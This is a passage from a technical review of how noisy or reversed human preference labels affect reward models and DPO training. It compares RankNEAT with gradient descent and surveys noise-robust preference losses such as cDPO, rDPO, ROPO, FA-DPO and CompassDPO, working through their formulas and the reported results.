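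In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this overoptimization comes from label noise. They simulated annotators with language models, using either a single GPT-4 prompt or a pool of 13 annotators built from three models and various prompts. They could also reverse a quarter of the labels at random. They trained reward models on each kind of data, used them for best-of-n sampling, and had the simulated annotators compare the chosen replies with those of an older OpenAI model.

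The win rate kept rising with n for both the single annotator and the pool when no label flips were added, but it rose and then fell when they were. The effect was strongest with both flips and the pool, though the flips accounted for most of it. Of the flip rates compared (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which quality declined.

Reward models trained on real human preferences also led to overoptimization. The human labels disagreed with a majority vote about 35% of the time, compared with 26% for the simulated annotators without flipped labels and 43% with flipped labels. This supports the view that inconsistent human labels contribute to overoptimization, but it doesn't rule out other causes, because people's preferences also differ from those of simulated annotators.

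Noise isn't necessary for overoptimization, either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found it with labels that had no random error. A large "gold" reward model replaced human judges, and the label always favoured the answer that this model scored higher. The smaller reward models trained on these labels were still imperfect copies of the gold model, and optimizing against them eventually lowered the gold score.

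*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15% label noise to the reward model's training data in such a setup, which lowered the gold score for every algorithm tested. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared noise-free labels with labels drawn at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, which makes close pairs the most likely to be reversed. The same type of curve fitted the gains in reward in both cases, but noise can still make those gains smaller, because curves of the same type can rise at different rates.

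Wrong labels also harm DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained with DPO on randomly flipped preferences with a model trained on the original labels, using a reward model to judge their replies to 2,000 prompts. If the flips had done no harm, the models trained on flipped preferences would have had a win rate of 50%. Their win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30%.

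Yet the same models became only slightly less accurate at picking the better answer in clean preference pairs. A model can rank two given answers correctly and still write worse ones, so developers should also evaluate the finished model's replies.

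## Does gradient descent get stuck on subjective labels? The comparison with evolutionary training

When a network memorizes wrong labels, gradient descent has fitted the training data too well. In principle, subjective labels could also cause the opposite problem, in which gradient descent gets stuck and never fits the labels properly. *RankNEAT* (Pinitas, Makantasis and colleagues, 2022) argued that such labels create "highly complex, deceptive and noisy loss landscapes" and that simulated evolution might therefore train networks better than gradient descent. Its experiments compared the two methods but didn't examine the loss landscape.

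### What "deceptive" means

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It copies the fitter candidates with small random changes, often combines parts of two of them, and repeats this for many generations.

The word "deceptive" comes from research on these algorithms. Under Goldberg's original definition of 1987, as Lehman and Stanley (2011) explain in *Abandoning Objectives*, a problem is deceptive if small parts of solutions that look good don't combine into the best solution. For example, suppose that each candidate is a string of three bits and its fitness depends only on the number of 1s:

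| Number of 1s | Strings | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 10 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 5 |
| 3 | 111 | 8 |

The best string is 000, but the four strings that start with 1 have an average fitness of 5, compared with 4.75 for the four that start with 0. Strings that start with 11 average 6.5, compared with 6 for those that start with 00. The same is true at every position, so an algorithm that builds on the partial strings with the best average fitness will move toward 111. These values meet the conditions for deception in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993), which also describes a six-bit function with two best strings and 20 misleading ones.

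Lehman and Stanley use the word more loosely, for any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows fitness is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. In their example, a robot in a maze gets a higher fitness score the closer it ends up to the exit. Robots that end up in dead ends near the exit score well, but the correct route first leads away from it. They evolved the robot's controller with NEAT, an algorithm that changes both the weights and the connections of a neural network. On the harder of two mazes, NEAT found a solution in 3 of 40 runs when it selected for fitness, 4 of 40 when it chose parents at random, and 39 of 40 when it rewarded robots only for ending up somewhere new.

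RankNEAT, a version of NEAT, also selects networks by how well they meet the objective, so it too could get stuck if subjective labels did create a deceptive landscape. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) describes deception as a problem for both reinforcement learning and ordinary evolutionary algorithms. Its remedy is to keep a varied collection of candidates, because a poor one may be a step towards a good one. *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) instead splits the goal into many smaller goals. RankNEAT protects variety in one way, by dividing the population into species of similar networks. Pinitas and colleagues note that this matters more when networks differ in size, and theirs hardly did.

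A failed search doesn't prove deception either. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* identifies deception as only one of several independent causes of failure.

### The RankNEAT experiment

Pinitas and colleagues used recordings and emotion labels from three simple video games: Endless, Pirates! and Run'N'Gun. People played each game for two minutes, then watched the recording and traced how their arousal rose and fell. The researchers rescaled each trace to run from 0 to 1, averaged it over three-second windows, and shifted it by one second to allow for reaction time. After cleaning, they had 262 recordings from 111 players.

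They then formed preference pairs from windows of the same recording whose arousal differed by more than a threshold of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.5. The 0.5 threshold left 28% as much data as the 0.15 threshold.

An image network that had already learned from ordinary photographs turned the 72 video frames in each window into 768 numbers, or features. The model's score for a window with features x is a weighted sum:

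s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈

Only the weights w changed during training. RankNet adjusted them by gradient descent on the pairwise logistic loss. RankNEAT evolved a population of 100 sets of weights, and the fitness of each set was the negative of the same loss, averaged over all the training pairs. RankNEAT could also delete or restore the connection between a feature and the score. Deleting a connection is the same as setting its weight to zero. NEAT normally adds new nodes, but Pinitas and colleagues turned this off.

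Both methods were tested on players left out of the training data, using ten different splits, and the whole experiment was repeated five times. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the model puts in the right order, so guessing would score 50%.

| Game | Threshold | RankNEAT, best accuracy (%) | RankNet, best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless | 0.5 | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| Endless | 0.25 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
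| Endless | 0.15 | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| Pirates! | 0.5 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Pirates! | 0.25 | 65.2 | 62.6 |
| Pirates! | 0.15 | 63.6 | 61.3 |
| Run'N'Gun | 0.5 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Run'N'Gun | 0.25 | 70.6 | 70.2 |
| Run'N'Gun | 0.15 | 68.4 | 67.8 |

At their best, the two methods performed similarly. RankNEAT was ahead in five of the nine comparisons and RankNet in four, with RankNEAT leading by 0.6 points on average. The nine comparisons are not independent, because the three thresholds reuse the same recordings from three games. RankNEAT's average lead comes entirely from Pirates!, the game on which both methods did worst, and RankNet was slightly ahead over the other two games combined. Pinitas and colleagues suggest that RankNEAT may be better suited to hard problems, but one game is little evidence for this.

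RankNEAT looks better when the methods are compared at the end of training. After 1,500 iterations, it was ahead by 1 to 5 points on average, and its lead was statistically significant in five of the nine comparisons. But RankNet's accuracy had been falling since about iteration 100, and Pinitas and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping would probably have prevented this. The table roughly shows what early stopping could achieve, although it overstates both methods' accuracy if, as it appears, the researchers used the test players to find each method's best point.

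The paper's confidence intervals show how much the results varied over five repeats of the experiment with different random choices, but not how much the results would change with different players.

### Why gradient descent was not stuck

The model in this experiment was too simple to have a deceptive loss landscape. Suppose that a player labelled window A as more exciting than window B, and let d be the list of differences between their features. The score difference is z = w · d, meaning each weight times the matching feature difference, added up. The loss for the pair is

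L(w) = ln(1 + e^(−w·d))

The logistic loss is convex and the score is a weighted sum, so the total training loss is convex in the weights, as in Joachims's Ranking SVM. It may have a flat minimum, or keep decreasing gently without reaching one, but it has no local minimum worse than the global one. Reversing a label only changes the sign of d, so the loss stays convex no matter how many labels are wrong, or why.

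For example, take a model with one feature and four training pairs. In every pair, one window's feature value is higher by 1. The player preferred that window in three of the pairs and the other window in the fourth. The training loss is

3 ln(1 + e^(−w)) + ln(1 + e^w)

Its slope is −2.52 at w = −2 and 0.97 at w = 5, so gradient descent increases w from −2 and decreases it from 5, towards the only minimum at w = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the player had preferred the other window in two of the four pairs, the only minimum would be at w = 0.

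Gradient descent may have been slow in the RankNEAT experiment, and its steps may have been erratic because each used few pairs, but it can't have been trapped in a local minimum above the lowest point of the bowl-shaped loss. RankNEAT couldn't reach a training loss below that point, because every network it could produce was a setting of the same 768 weights, with some of them at zero.

Deception would mean that gradient descent fails to lower the training loss, whereas overfitting means that it keeps lowering the loss after its predictions for new people have stopped improving. RankNet's accuracy on new players rose and then fell, which is consistent with overfitting. Pinitas and colleagues also interpret the results this way, and conclude that evolution can overcome overfitting. The experiment is therefore evidence about how well the two methods generalize to new players, and doesn't support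 the claim that subjective labels make landscapes deceptive.

### Why RankNEAT overfitted less

Pinitas and colleagues think deleting connections may be largely responsible for RankNEAT's good results, because it removes features unrelated to arousal. RankNEAT's best networks had 5% to 6% fewer connections than RankNet, or about 40 fewer out of 768. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by running RankNEAT without deletion. They also didn't train RankNet with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights towards zero, the obvious equivalent for gradient descent.

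Another possibility is that RankNEAT had not trained long enough to overfit, since a slow search can have the same effect as early stopping. With a population of 100, its 1,500 iterations were only 15 generations, and some runs were still improving when training ended.

Evolutionary training doesn't prevent overfitting in general. In preliminary experiments, Pinitas and colleagues let RankNEAT add nodes, and it quickly overfitted to the training players and did poorly on the test players. The final model's simplicity may have mattered more than how they trained it.

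### Comparing the cost of the two methods

It is also unclear whether the two methods had the same amount of computation. Pinitas and colleagues counted either one RankNet epoch or the evaluation of one RankNEAT network as one iteration. According to their description, a RankNet epoch used 10 random pairs, while a RankNEAT evaluation used every training pair.

If the threshold kept only a tenth of the possible pairs, RankNEAT would still process about 700 times as many pairs per iteration as RankNet. A two-minute recording has 40 windows, which make up to 780 pairs, so the 93 or so training recordings for Endless would provide about 7,000 pairs after thresholding. However, a gradient shows how to change all 768 weights at once, while a fitness score only measures how good one set of weights is.

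RankNEAT nevertheless ran 57% to 72% faster than RankNet, partly because it could evaluate many networks in parallel. This difference is hard to explain if RankNet processed only 10 pairs at a time. The program may have had a large fixed overhead, or an epoch may have covered more data than the description suggests. Pinitas and colleagues say there is no straightforward way to compare the two methods fairly, so their results at equal numbers of iterations can't be treated as results for equal amounts of computation.

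### Later work on evolutionary training

*Advancing Affect Modelling via Representation Learning* (Pinitas, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, lists RankNEAT among work outside its scope. This doesn't count against RankNEAT, because the dissertation focuses on contrastive learning, in which a network learns to represent moments with similar emotion labels in similar ways. However, the dissertation's summary says that RankNEAT "consistently outperforms gradient-based approaches", which the 2022 accuracies don't support.

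Interest in evolutionary training has since grown among researchers who work on language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to adjust all the parameters of models with up to 8 billion of them. At each step, the method makes N copies of the model and adds a different set of small random changes, ε, to each copy's parameters. It then measures each copy's reward and updates the original parameters θ:

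θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

Here Zₙ is the reward of copy n, rescaled so that the average is zero, and α is the learning rate. The update adds changes that led to above-average rewards and subtracts those that led to below-average rewards. Qiu and colleagues needed only 30 copies per step, while earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

Researchers tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target using given numbers, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 points on average. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that use gradients raised it by less: PPO by 17.9 points and GRPO by about 21.

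Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reward landscape is jagged and that averaging over many nearby versions of the model smooths it out. This resembles the RankNEAT hypothesis, but they say direct evidence is still missing. They also link the jaggedness to rewards that arrive only after a long answer, not to subjective labels. A program can check Countdown answers without human judgement.

Later results were less favourable to evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that they came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but it did not reproduce the wide lead over GRPO that Qiu and colleagues had reported on Countdown. The difference may be due to how each team set up GRPO or measured performance. The paper also reports catastrophic forgetting, in which models lose abilities they had before. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports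 that researchers attribute this forgetting to larger changes spread over more of the parameters.

### Flat minima

Deception aside, evolution strategies might still help with noisy labels because they tend to favour flat minima, which are low points in the landscape where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. Evolution strategies improve the average result of many slightly altered models, and that average is worse around a sharp minimum, where the same small changes raise the loss a lot.

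Near a minimum, the loss along one parameter rises by roughly ax²/2, where a is the curvature and x is the distance from the minimum. If the random changes to the parameter have a standard deviation of 0.1, they add 0.5 to the average loss when the curvature is 100, but only 0.005 when it is 1. Evolution strategies minimize this average, so they would favor the flat minimum even if the loss at the sharp one were 0.4 lower.

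If a network memorizes wrong labels by settling into sharp minima, this preference could reduce memorization. The language-model studies don't test this idea, because they use computed rewards. The preference also doesn't explain RankNEAT's results, because RankNEAT scores each network individually rather than averaging over its neighbours.

### Testing for deception in a deep network

To find out whether subjective labels can create deceptive landscapes, researchers would need to train a network with hidden layers, because its loss can have more than one local minimum. They would also need to report the training loss, because low accuracy on new people could mean either that gradient descent got stuck or that it overfitted.

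A high training loss doesn't show that gradient descent got stuck, because noisy labels raise the lowest possible loss. Suppose everyone agrees which item is better in each pair, but 16% of the labels are reversed at random. If the network can't identify the reversed labels, its average loss can't fall below about 0.44. To show that gradient descent got stuck at 0.44, someone would have to find parameters for the same network with a clearly lower training loss, for example by evolutionary training or by running gradient descent from many starting points.

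The test would also need a comparison with objective labels. Researchers could train the same network on the same game recordings to predict the player's score, once with correct labels and once with some of them reversed at random. If gradient descent ended further from the best known loss with human arousal labels than with either set of score labels, this would suggest that something about subjective judgement makes the search harder.

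Existing results suggest that deep networks usually fit wrong labels easily. A transformer that Liu and Lu trained on arithmetic reproduced all the wrong answers in its training data. Those errors were random, though, and the result might be different for human judgements.

To compare the methods' accuracy on new people fairly, developers should use one group of players to choose when to stop training with each method and another group to measure accuracy. They should also compare the methods after the same amount of computation, and run evolution with and without deleting connections.

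## Losses that allow for reversed labels

Deep networks can usually fit wrong labels, so a practical remedy is to change the training loss. Under the logistic loss, a reversed label has more influence on the model's updates as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. The two simplest alternatives assume that every label has the same known probability, ε, of being reversed.

### Label smoothing

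Let L = −ln σ(z) be the logistic loss for a recorded preference, and let L′ = −ln σ(−z) be the loss with the label reversed. Label smoothing trains on a weighted average:

(1 − ε)L + εL′

Eric Mitchell applied this to DPO in a 2023 note and called the result conservative DPO, or cDPO. It is the same as giving every pair a soft label of 1 − ε, so the loss is lowest at

z = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

or 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Beyond that point training pulls the two scores back together. A network can still memorize a reversed label, but it gains nothing by becoming very confident in it.

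Smoothing further weakens preferences that reversed labels have already weakened, because it adds more weight to the reversed preference. If everyone prefers answer A and 20% of the labels are reversed, the plain loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.39 and the smoothed loss at 0.75.

### An unbiased correction

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

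[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

This is robust DPO, or rDPO. Averaged over random flips, it equals the loss on clean labels. To prove this, let L be the loss for the correct label. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct, and the pair contributes the expression above. With probability ε the record is reversed, so L and L′ swap places. The average is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)L − εL′] + ε[(1 − ε)L′ − εL]} / (1 − 2ε)

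The L′ terms cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the average is L.

At z = 2 and ε = 0.2, L is 0.127 and L′ is 2.127. The smoothed loss is 0.53 and the corrected loss is −0.54. If the label on the same pair were reversed, the corrected loss would be 2.79. With a 0.2 probability of reversal, the expected corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 ≈ 0.13, which matches the clean loss L.

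With unlimited data and a flip rate of 20%, the three losses lead to these score differences:

| True preference for A | Clean labels, plain loss | Noisy labels, plain loss | Noisy labels, smoothed | Noisy labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 4.60 |

All of them put A first, so in this ideal case the correction changes only how strong the preference looks.

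Real datasets usually have one label per pair, and there the correction has a serious weakness. Because L′ = L + z, the corrected loss can also be written as

L − εz / (1 − 2ε)

As z grows, L approaches zero but the other term keeps falling, so the loss on a single pair has no lower bound. With ε = 0.2, it is about −3.3 at z = 10 and −33 at z = 100. If the dataset contained reversed copies of the pair, their rising loss would offset the fall. Without them, a large network can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident in every label, including the wrong ones.

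The correction also makes training noisier. At ε = 0.2, the gap between the loss for a correct label and the loss for a reversed one is 1.67 times as large as under the plain loss, which multiplies the variance from flips by about 2.8.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) credits rDPO to Chowdhury and his co-authors but prints the smoothing formula under that name, so published results for "rDPO" need some care. The gradient shows which loss a program uses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient's size as 1 − σ(z) − ε for cDPO and 1 − σ(z) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO, which agrees with the formulas above. At z = 0 and ε = 0.2, the size is 0.30 for cDPO and 0.83 for rDPO.

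### Limiting the pull of badly fitting pairs

Neither formula identifies which labels are wrong, and both still let a badly fitting pair pull hard on the model. ROPO, a method that Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, developed for language models, weakens that pull by adding a second term to the logistic loss. The term is σ(−z), the probability that the model gives to the rejected answer, so it can't exceed 1 however badly the pair fits. Its average over random flips is

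(1 − ε)σ(−z) + εσ(z) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(−z)

Flipped labels shrink this term and add a constant, but they don't move its minimum as long as the flip rate ε is below 0.5. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the exact rate.

However, the new term ignores the strength of a preference. Even if only 60% of people prefer A, the term is lowest when the model is certain that A is preferred. Liang and colleagues keep some of the logistic loss for this reason, though in their main experiments they weight the new term 14 times as heavily.

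The table shows how strongly each loss pulls towards the recorded label, with ε = 0.2 for smoothing and the correction. ROPO's pull is scaled to a maximum of 1, so the columns are best compared by how they change with z.

| z | Plain | Smoothed | Corrected | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.26 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

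ROPO's loss gives the most weight to pairs whose two replies the model scores about equally. The full method also removes badly fitting pairs and generates replacements, but Liang and colleagues tested the loss by itself too. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had GPT-4 compare its replies with those of an older OpenAI model. With 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the new loss won 89.2%, 87.6% and 86.3% of comparisons, while the one trained with DPO won 90.6%, 86.2% and 82.7%. The new loss seems to lower the win rate slightly when no flips are added and to help more as flips increase. However, the DPO figure for unflipped labels comes from an existing model trained by another team.

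Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues published in 2025, uses distributionally robust optimization, a way of training for data whose distribution may differ from that of the training set. It takes the negative logarithm of an average over the batch. With its extra setting at 1, the loss is

−ln(average of σ(z))

and each pair's usual gradient is multiplied by a weight proportional to σ(z). A correct label at z = 3 and a reversed one at z = −3 then pull equally hard, whereas under the plain loss the reversed one pulls 20 times as hard.

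ROPO and Dr. DPO reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability, but such a label may be right. If most annotators mistake length for quality, these losses will reduce the influence of the few labels that favour a better, shorter answer.

### A flip rate for each pair

FA-DPO, short for flipping-aware DPO, lets the flip rate differ from pair to pair. Xu and colleagues use the loss

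−ln[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

where ε is now the flip rate for that particular pair. The expression in square brackets is the probability of the recorded choice once flips are allowed for. With unlimited data and the right flip rate, this loss recovers the clean preferences, as robust DPO does. But it is bounded, and for ε = 0.2 it always lies between 0.22 and 1.61.

The size of its gradient is

(1 − 2ε)σ(z)σ(−z) / [(1 − 2ε)σ(z) + ε]

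For ε = 0.2, this is 0.30 at z = 0, 0.12 at z = −3 and 0.007 at z = −6. A pair with a flip rate of 0.5 has no effect on training, and a higher flip rate pushes training towards the opposite of the recorded choice.

A small logistic regression predicts each pair's flip rate from the lengths of the two answers, the probabilities the language model gives them, and their scores. After a warm-up stage, training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

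A good start matters partly because the flip rate can't be estimated from the labels alone. If 90% of people prefer A and 20% of labels are reversed, 74% of the labels will favour A. The share is also 74% if only 10% prefer A and 80% of labels are reversed. The proof that FA-DPO finds the right flip rates therefore assumes that the language model's preferences are already accurate.

FA-DPO also can't represent a bias in a particular direction. Its features are the average and the absolute difference of each measurement, which are the same whichever answer won. The regression can learn that errors are more common when the answers differ greatly in length, but it can't learn that the errors usually favour the longer one.

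Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on flips that depended on the pair. They built a random logistic model from similar features and flipped every label to which it gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. With Pythia-1B, a small language model, accuracy on clean UltraFeedback pairs changed as follows:

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
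| 10% | 61.8 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 71.0 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

FA-DPO's lead is large, but the test favors it because the simulated errors follow the kind of pattern its regression is designed to detect. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by limiting the regression to the length features. The models differed less in the quality of their written replies. With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO's replies beat the starting model's 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.1% for cDPO and 64.4% for DPO.

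### Estimating whether each label is right

Another approach estimates the probability that each recorded label is correct and trains on both directions in proportion. Bayes' rule gives this probability as

w = (1 − ε)σ(z) / [(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

and the loss for the pair is wL + (1 − w)L′, with w fixed during each update. Suppose that ε = 0.2 and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.1. Then w = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.31, so most of the weight goes to the reverse of the label. The gradient still points towards the recorded choice, but its size is 0.21 instead of 0.90.

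For the same flip rate, this gradient is identical to FA-DPO's, so in practice the methods differ in how they estimate the flip rate. RE-PO (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating which labels are right and refitting the model. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes RE-PO as reweighting the recorded and reversed directions, and notes that it can be combined with several preference losses.

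Both kinds of estimate depend on the model's own scores. If the network has memorized every label, σ(z) is close to 1 for all of them, so they all look correct. If it has learned a bias, the labels that contradict the bias look wrong.

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose, adds the possibility that neither answer is clearly better and the label carries little information. It first converts z into a relative score, u, by subtracting the recent average of z and dividing by its recent standard deviation. It then gives the pair three weights that add up to 1. Before this scaling, they are

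- label correct: a × e^(u/t)
- label reversed: b × e^(−u/t)
- near tie: c × e^(−|u|/k)

where a, b and c are starting weights, and t and k control how quickly the weights change with u. Training combines L, L′ and a tie loss, which is lowest when the two scores are equal, according to these weights. PLC-DPO begins with plain DPO and later gives the combined loss more influence on pairs where one of the three weights is clearly largest.

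For example, if the starting weights are equal and t = k = 1, the reversed label gets 96% of the weight for a pair at u = −2. Because u is relative, a label can look reversed even when the model agrees with it. If z averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a pair at z = 1 has u = −1, and the reversed label gets 79% of the weight.

The weight given to reversal rises with the share of reversed labels but isn't a reliable estimate of it. When Cho and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels, 26.5% of the total weight went to reversal, and when they reversed 30%, 47.0% did. Some of the excess may come from errors already in the data. With 20% of labels reversed, a reversed pair had a higher reversal weight than an untouched pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

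The near-tie weight matters less than the reversal weight. With equal starting weights, it can't exceed one third, and a pair at u = 0 gets the DPO loss. Removing it lowered PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO over four tests from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversal weight lowered it to 51.6%. The near-tie weight may matter more when ties are common. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equally rated answers.

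### Comparisons with injected flips

In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods at four flip rates. Their own method, also called CompassDPO, changes the loss within each batch. After the first 30% of training, it selects the few pairs with the most negative z and mixes the reversed loss into theirs. It then partly caps the highest 30% of losses in the batch, so that no small group of pairs dominates the update.

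In one experiment, Pythia-2.8B was trained on about 27,000 pairs labelled for safety, with some labels flipped at random. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether each model's reply was safer than the preferred reply in the dataset. The untrained model won 40.2% of these comparisons. IPO is a DPO variant that uses a squared loss.

| Method | Win rate, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Gain over untrained model still left at 30% |
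|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 40% |
| IPO | 45.3 | 43.6 | 43.4 | 42.2 | 40% |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 42.7 | 50% |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 46.3 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 44% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 56.6 | 54.8 | 52.9 | 74% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 76% |

CompassDPO came first at every flip rate and kept the largest share of its gain. Its win rate was already 15.7 points above DPO's before Liu and colleagues flipped any labels, and 13.3 points above when they flipped 30%, so its lead didn't grow with noise. The share of unsafe replies, as judged by a separate safety model, rose from 13% to 22% for CompassDPO and from 57% to 69% for DPO.

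A lead with no added flips could mean that the original labels contain many errors, or that the method trains the model further in the same amount of time. Results on three larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, fit the second explanation. With no added flips, rDPO beat DPO by 7 to 13 points, while cDPO trailed DPO by 1 to 10 points. rDPO's correction keeps pushing the scores apart, whereas cDPO's smoothing stops at a fixed gap. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to tune the learning rate and stopping point separately for each loss.

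Liu and colleagues also didn't tune all the methods equally well. They examined CompassDPO's main settings on this model and test set, but gave the other methods the settings recommended in earlier papers. If they fixed ε that way too, its single value can't have matched all four flip rates.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with other methods when 5% to 30% of the labels were flipped. A reward model compared each model's replies to 80 questions with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate would be a draw.

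| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With only 80 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO at the two higher flip rates could be due to chance. It is also unclear which loss the rDPO row represents, because Cho and colleagues credit it to a paper whose method Sun and colleagues list separately as R-DPO.

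In all four of these studies, the authors' own method did best overall, and the other methods' rankings changed from study to study. Dr. DPO was a strong second in the CompassDPO experiments but did worse than ROPO in Cho and colleagues' test. ROPO beat every competitor in its own paper but averaged only 46.7% against DPO over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark that Cho and colleagues tried.

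Apart from the FA-DPO experiments, these tests used uniform flips, which are easier to handle than mistakes that all favour long answers. The data also contained errors before the flips were injected. If 16% of the original labels are wrong, flipping 20% at random makes about 30% wrong, so a developer who sets ε to the injected rate will underestimate the total error rate. Attackers can choose to flip the most damaging pairs, so *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) removes or downweights the pairs whose reversal would change the gradient most.

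### Choosing a loss when the flip rate is unknown

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of ε, which the developer can check by measuring how often the labels contradict a trained model's most confident predictions on held-out pairs. If flips are uniform, this rate can't fall below ε even for a perfect model, apart from sampling error. So if 8% of these labels contradict the model, 20% is too high an estimate of the uniform flip rate.

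In robust DPO (rDPO), it is safer for the developer's guess of the flip rate, ε, to be too low than too high. If a share q of the records favours A, the corrected loss fits a preference of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). Suppose that 90% of people prefer A and the true flip rate is 10%, so that q = 82%. A guess of 5% gives a preference of 86%, which undoes about half of the damage. A guess of 20% gives 103%, which no finite score difference can match, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Liang and colleagues object that rDPO fully cancels the noise only when ε is exactly right, but a low guess still helps.

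Developers should choose ε by comparing accuracy on held-out pairs and the quality of the finished model's replies. The corrected loss is a poor basis for this choice, because raising ε lowers it on every pair that the model ranks as labelled. Held-out values of FA-DPO's loss, however, are comparable across flip rates, because that loss is always the negative log-probability of the recorded label.

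When each pair has only one label and the network is large enough to memorize them, label smoothing with a small ε or FA-DPO's loss with a single flip rate is safer than robust DPO, because neither rewards unlimited confidence. If several people labelled each pair, the share of them who chose each answer is a better target than one ε for the whole dataset. ROPO and Dr. DPO don't need a flip rate, but a developer who uses either should read a sample of the pairs it downweights most. If many of those pairs show people preferring a refusal or a short answer for good reasons, the loss is suppressing real preferences.

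## Finding, removing and relabelling suspect pairs

A robust loss limits the effect of wrong labels but leaves them in the dataset. Developers can also search for the wrong labels and remove or reverse them. Cho and colleagues make a similar decision inside the loss, but a separate search lets people inspect the suspect pairs before training continues.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three fixes for preference data with 15% noise: drop pairs on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree, discard pairs whose label conflicts with a reward model's scores, and relabel the most uncertain pairs. With three annotators, the agreement rule keeps only unanimous pairs, because a two-to-one split is 67% agreement. The rule also needs several labels per pair, which most datasets lack, so developers often use a model to find errors. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) supports this kind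 of filtering. It found that an independent reward model's scores conflicted with a noticeable share of the labels in public DPO datasets.

### Small-loss selection

Small-loss selection trains a model briefly, computes the loss on every pair and keeps the pairs with the lowest loss. If the model has learned the general pattern but hasn't yet memorized individual mistakes, a reversed label contradicts the pattern and has a high loss. Under the pairwise logistic loss, a value above 0.69 means the model scores the rejected item higher.

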